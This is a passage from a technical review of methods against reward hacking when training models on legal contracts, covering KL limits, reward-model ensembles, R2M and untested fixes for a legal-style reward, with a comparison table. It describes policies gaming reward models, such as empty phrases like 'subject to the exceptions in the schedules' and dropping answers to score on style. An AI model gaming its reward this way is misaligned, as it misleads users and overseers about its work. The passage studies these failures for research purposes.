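The information R2M uses does not include an independent reading of the contract. If the reward model prefers Summary B, R2M records B as the winner and trains on that label. R2M is better suited to a reward model that has gone out of date than to one trained on systematically wrong labels. To correct Labeller 2's errors, a developer would need new labels from someone who had read Schedule 4.

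### KL limits and ensembles

A simpler safeguard is to limit how far the policy can move from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did little more than stop training earlier, and Sahoo and Shenk's experiment with legal style is a further reason not to rely on it. They used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02, and while accuracy was falling early in training, the logged KL divergence rose only from 0.0009 to 0.0073. If those figures are averages per token, as is common in training logs, 0.0073 amounts to about 1 over a 140-token answer. A limit based on the summarisation policies of 2020, which stopped at KL divergences of 14 and 18, would not have prevented any of this decline in accuracy.

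By contrast, R2M's policies moved further from the starting model than those trained with a fixed reward model, yet they performed better. The size of the change therefore does not reliably show whether it is harmful or useful.

An ensemble is another common safeguard. Several reward models score each response, and training uses their average, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two methods lower the reward when the models disagree, since disagreement can be a warning. Suppose a summary with the empty phrase "subject to the exceptions in the schedules" gets scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, while an honest summary gets 1.5 from all five models. The first summary has the higher average, 1.8 to 1.5, but the honest summary gets the higher reward if training uses the lowest score, 1.5 to 1.

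The same rule can also discard a correct minority score. If only one of the five reward models has learned that recall costs are important, Summary A might get those same scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5. Using the lowest score would then favour a bland summary that leaves out the exception. No rule for combining the scores can correct an error that all five models share.

Eisenstein and colleagues, in a 2024 study that Yang and colleagues cite, concluded that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Training and running several reward models is also expensive when each must read a sixty-page contract for every response. Rubric Dropout achieves some of the same variety with one grader and no additional calls.

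### Proposed repairs for a legal reward

Sahoo and Shenk's reward for legal style produced a policy that rarely answered the question. They proposed several fixes but have not tested any.

The main proposal is to add a correctness term to the reward, equal to w for a right answer, −w for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one. For a given text, adding a correct answer would then always raise the reward. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that w must exceed about 2 for a short correct answer to compete with the trained policy's responses, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 for style, while those responses averaged about 1.0.

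This calculation assumes that the answer is right. Before training, the model was right on 55.6% of the questions it answered, so the expected value of answering was (0.556 − 0.444) × w, or about 0.11w. To close a gap of 2.1 on average, w would have to be about 19. A weight of 2 would still encourage the policy to add an answer to a long text, but it would not make short answers attractive until the policy became much more accurate. A mixed reward is plausible in principle. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open questions worked better together than either alone.

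The second proposal is a penalty of at least 0.5 for leaving out the answer. Applying it does not require knowing the correct answer, and it would probably lead the model to include answers again, but a guess would avoid the penalty as well as a reasoned conclusion would.

Sahoo and Shenk also suggest putting the answer first and capping the reward for length below the token limit. In their experiment, the cap would have to be below about 193 words, the average length of the trained responses. Both changes address truncation directly and take almost no extra effort. A contract summariser could begin with the liability cap and its exceptions instead of following the order of the clauses, though the developer would still have to know what should come first.

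Their last proposal is to count only citations that appear in a case database. Adding a cap on the number of rewarded citations would discourage lists of real but irrelevant cases, and a grader could check whether each case supports the sentence that cites it.

### How far the tests are from a long contract

The table compares the evidence for each method by the text used and the people or systems that judged the result.

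| Method | Source of drift addressed | Longest or most specialist text tested | Did experts judge the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rubrics and reward models (LexReward) | Wrong labels | Chinese legal tasks, with grader inputs of up to 8,192 tokens | No; they helped to design the criteria |
| Rubric rewards for long documents (*Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*) | Wrong labels | Ten domains, in a window of 262,144 tokens | Results given as rubric scores |
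| Grouped criteria (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | Exploitation by the policy | Medical consultations | Results measured against doctors' criteria |
| Hidden criteria (Rubric Dropout) | Exploitation by the policy | Medical and science questions | No; an AI judge applied the criteria |
| Label chosen first (RMBoost) | Wrong labels | Reddit posts and Wikipedia passages | No specialist tasks |
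| Pairs ordered by difficulty (Curriculum-RLAIF) | Poor fit of the reward model | General alignment tests | None reported |
| Reward model updated during training (R2M) | Exploitation by the policy | Reddit summaries of up to 50 tokens; general dialogue | No specialist tasks |
| KL limit | Exploitation by the policy | Reddit posts; legal questions of up to 512 tokens | No; ordinary labellers or known answers |
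| Ensemble of reward models | Errors that the models do not share | School mathematics, for selecting answers | No; known answers |
| Correctness term, answer first, length cap and citation lookup (Sahoo and Shenk) | Exploitation by the policy | None | Not tested |
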